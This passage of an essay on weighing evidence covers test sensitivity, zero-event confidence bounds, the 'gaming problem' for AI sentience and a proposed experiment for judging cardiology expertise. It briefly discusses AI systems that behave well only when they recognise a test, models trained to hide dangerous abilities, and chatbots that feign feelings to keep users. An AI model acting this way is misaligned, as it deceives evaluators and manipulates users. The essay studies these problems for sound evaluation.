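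A no is strong evidence in such a case only if the test catches most systems that have the trait. Suppose that 20 per cent of systems like this one can help make a poison, and that the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless systems. If it catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems, a clean result is 9.5 times as likely from a harmless system as from a dangerous one (0.95/0.10), and it lowers the probability of danger from 20 to about 3 per cent. If the test catches only 30 per cent, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability falls only to about 16 per cent. To estimate how many dangerous systems the test catches, evaluators need to try it on systems they know have the ability, including some that developers have deliberately trained to hide it.

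Evaluators can then make the limited claim that this system, with these prompts, tools and number of attempts, did not do the harmful thing, although systems known to be capable of it did it under the same conditions. *Missing data as data* describes a simple way to quantify such a result. If something never happens in n cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. After 300 conversations without a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 10,000 harmful answers in a million conversations.

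The rule assumes that the cases tested are representative of the cases that matter. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If nearly everyone answered, and answered truthfully, burglaries are probably rare or absent there. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test is like a resident who conceals a burglary, and more tests of the same kind will not bring the interval closer to the truth.

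Researchers are often careful about these limits in recent evaluations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4's "within the linguistic feature space captured by the encoding model", so other features might separate them better. *Cultural Competence in Context* limits its result to one model, prompt and group of judges, and says that identification ratios alone can't show whether the machine was skilful or the judges were poor. When Epoch AI reported in 2026 that two models had failed to match a human training method, it specified the models, the computing time and the lack of internet access. The paper that found AI agents "can't yet" do open-ended research limits its claim to the present in its title, since a later model may succeed.

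### Traits without agreed holders

All of these calculations require holders and pretenders whose status the experimenters already know. When blind people pass as sighted by describing visual experiences they may never have had, experimenters can count a false alarm because an eye examination would confirm the blindness. No such examination exists for sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Most people agree that other people are sentient, but there is no agreed set of fluent speakers who are not. Experimenters therefore can't measure how often judges wrongly accept non-sentient machines or correctly recognize sentient ones, because they would first have to know which machines are sentient.

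The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a further difficulty the gaming problem. In an essay quoted by York University's YFile (2023), they say gaming occurs when non-sentient systems use human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people of their sentience. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They argue that when gaming occurs, the behaviour is no longer evidence of sentience.

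A language model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings might produce such descriptions whether or not it had feelings. If it is equally likely to do so in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a moving account of loneliness leaves the odds of sentience unchanged. The gaming problem therefore makes the account useless for ruling sentience out as well as for confirming it.

According to an essay extract published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023), a system without feelings could still try to convince people that it has them, because persuading users could serve many objectives that don't require feelings. For example, a companion chatbot might keep its users longer if they believe that it misses them. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* notes that even if a system showed every marker of sentience, it would still be unclear whether the markers came from sentience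 or from having learned to persuade.

Researchers have therefore looked for evidence other than a system's statements about itself. In Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, Birch says there is no comprehensive test for AI sentience. The article describes a study he co-authored that builds on experiments with hermit crabs. A team gave the crabs electric shocks of varying strength and noted how strong a shock it took to make them abandon their shells. A similar choice by a language model is harder to interpret because the model, unlike a crab, was trained on a great deal of human writing about pain, including how people weigh it against other things, and may be imitating that writing.

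People can also use the word "imitation" as an excuse to ignore any evidence. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, calls this the mimicry trap. People admit that someone or something has performed well but deny that the performance counts, because they have already decided that the performer can't be intelligent. His examples include the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published poetry in the eighteenth century, and modern debates about animals and language models.

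Gilestro is writing about intelligence, where good performance is more direct evidence than it is for feelings. A machine that solves a new problem has solved it however it learned to, but it may describe pain without feeling any. His warning still applies to the gaming problem. Andrews and Birch have a specific reason to expect human-like talk from a non-sentient model, which is that it was trained on human writing. Without such a reason, calling a behaviour imitation merely assumes that the ratio is 1. Sceptics can avoid this assumption by saying in advance what behaviour they would accept as evidence and why training alone would be unlikely to produce it.

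### A test for the hospital

For traits with known holders, the hospital could measure how much evidence its judges' verdicts provide before relying on them. It would recruit practising cardiologists as holders. The pretenders should include laypeople with a search engine, medical students who have read some cardiology, and AI systems that have done badly on the sealed patient files. The last group matters most because the hospital wants to judge a machine. All candidates should have the same reason to convince the judges and write answers of similar length, and the human holders and pretenders should be similar in age. Otherwise, judges may respond to something other than the trait, as may have happened in Arsal and colleagues' experiment.

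The judges would also be cardiologists, and they would question one candidate at a time, so each could accept or refuse any number. The hospital would ask them half the time whether the candidate knows cardiology and half the time whether the candidate is bluffing. If judges accept more candidates under the first question than under the second, they have a habit of saying yes. If they accept equally many under both but still let in too many pretenders, they have a habit of believing people. If looking for the holder gives a real advantage, d' would be higher under the first question.

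Judges would rate their confidence, but the hospital should check those ratings against the known candidates, because confidence can be a poor guide to good method. In the Finnish experiment, judges who had looked at least once for signs of a personal self were less confident in their final verdicts than other judges, although that strategy was right more often than wrong. The hospital can calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each level of confidence and ignore verdicts at any level where the ratio is close to 1.

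Some of the questions should have answers in the sealed files, so the managers can mark the replies without relying on anyone's impression. The judges could ask whatever else they liked. If their verdicts after free conversation predict a candidate's score on the sealed cases no better than chance, the hospital can drop the conversations and use only the sealed cases.

The hospital needs many candidates as well as many judges, because extra verdicts on the same few people can't show how much candidates vary. If 100 holders and 100 pretenders were each judged once and the measured ratio was 1.4, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8. With 400 of each, the range would narrow to 1.3 to 1.6.
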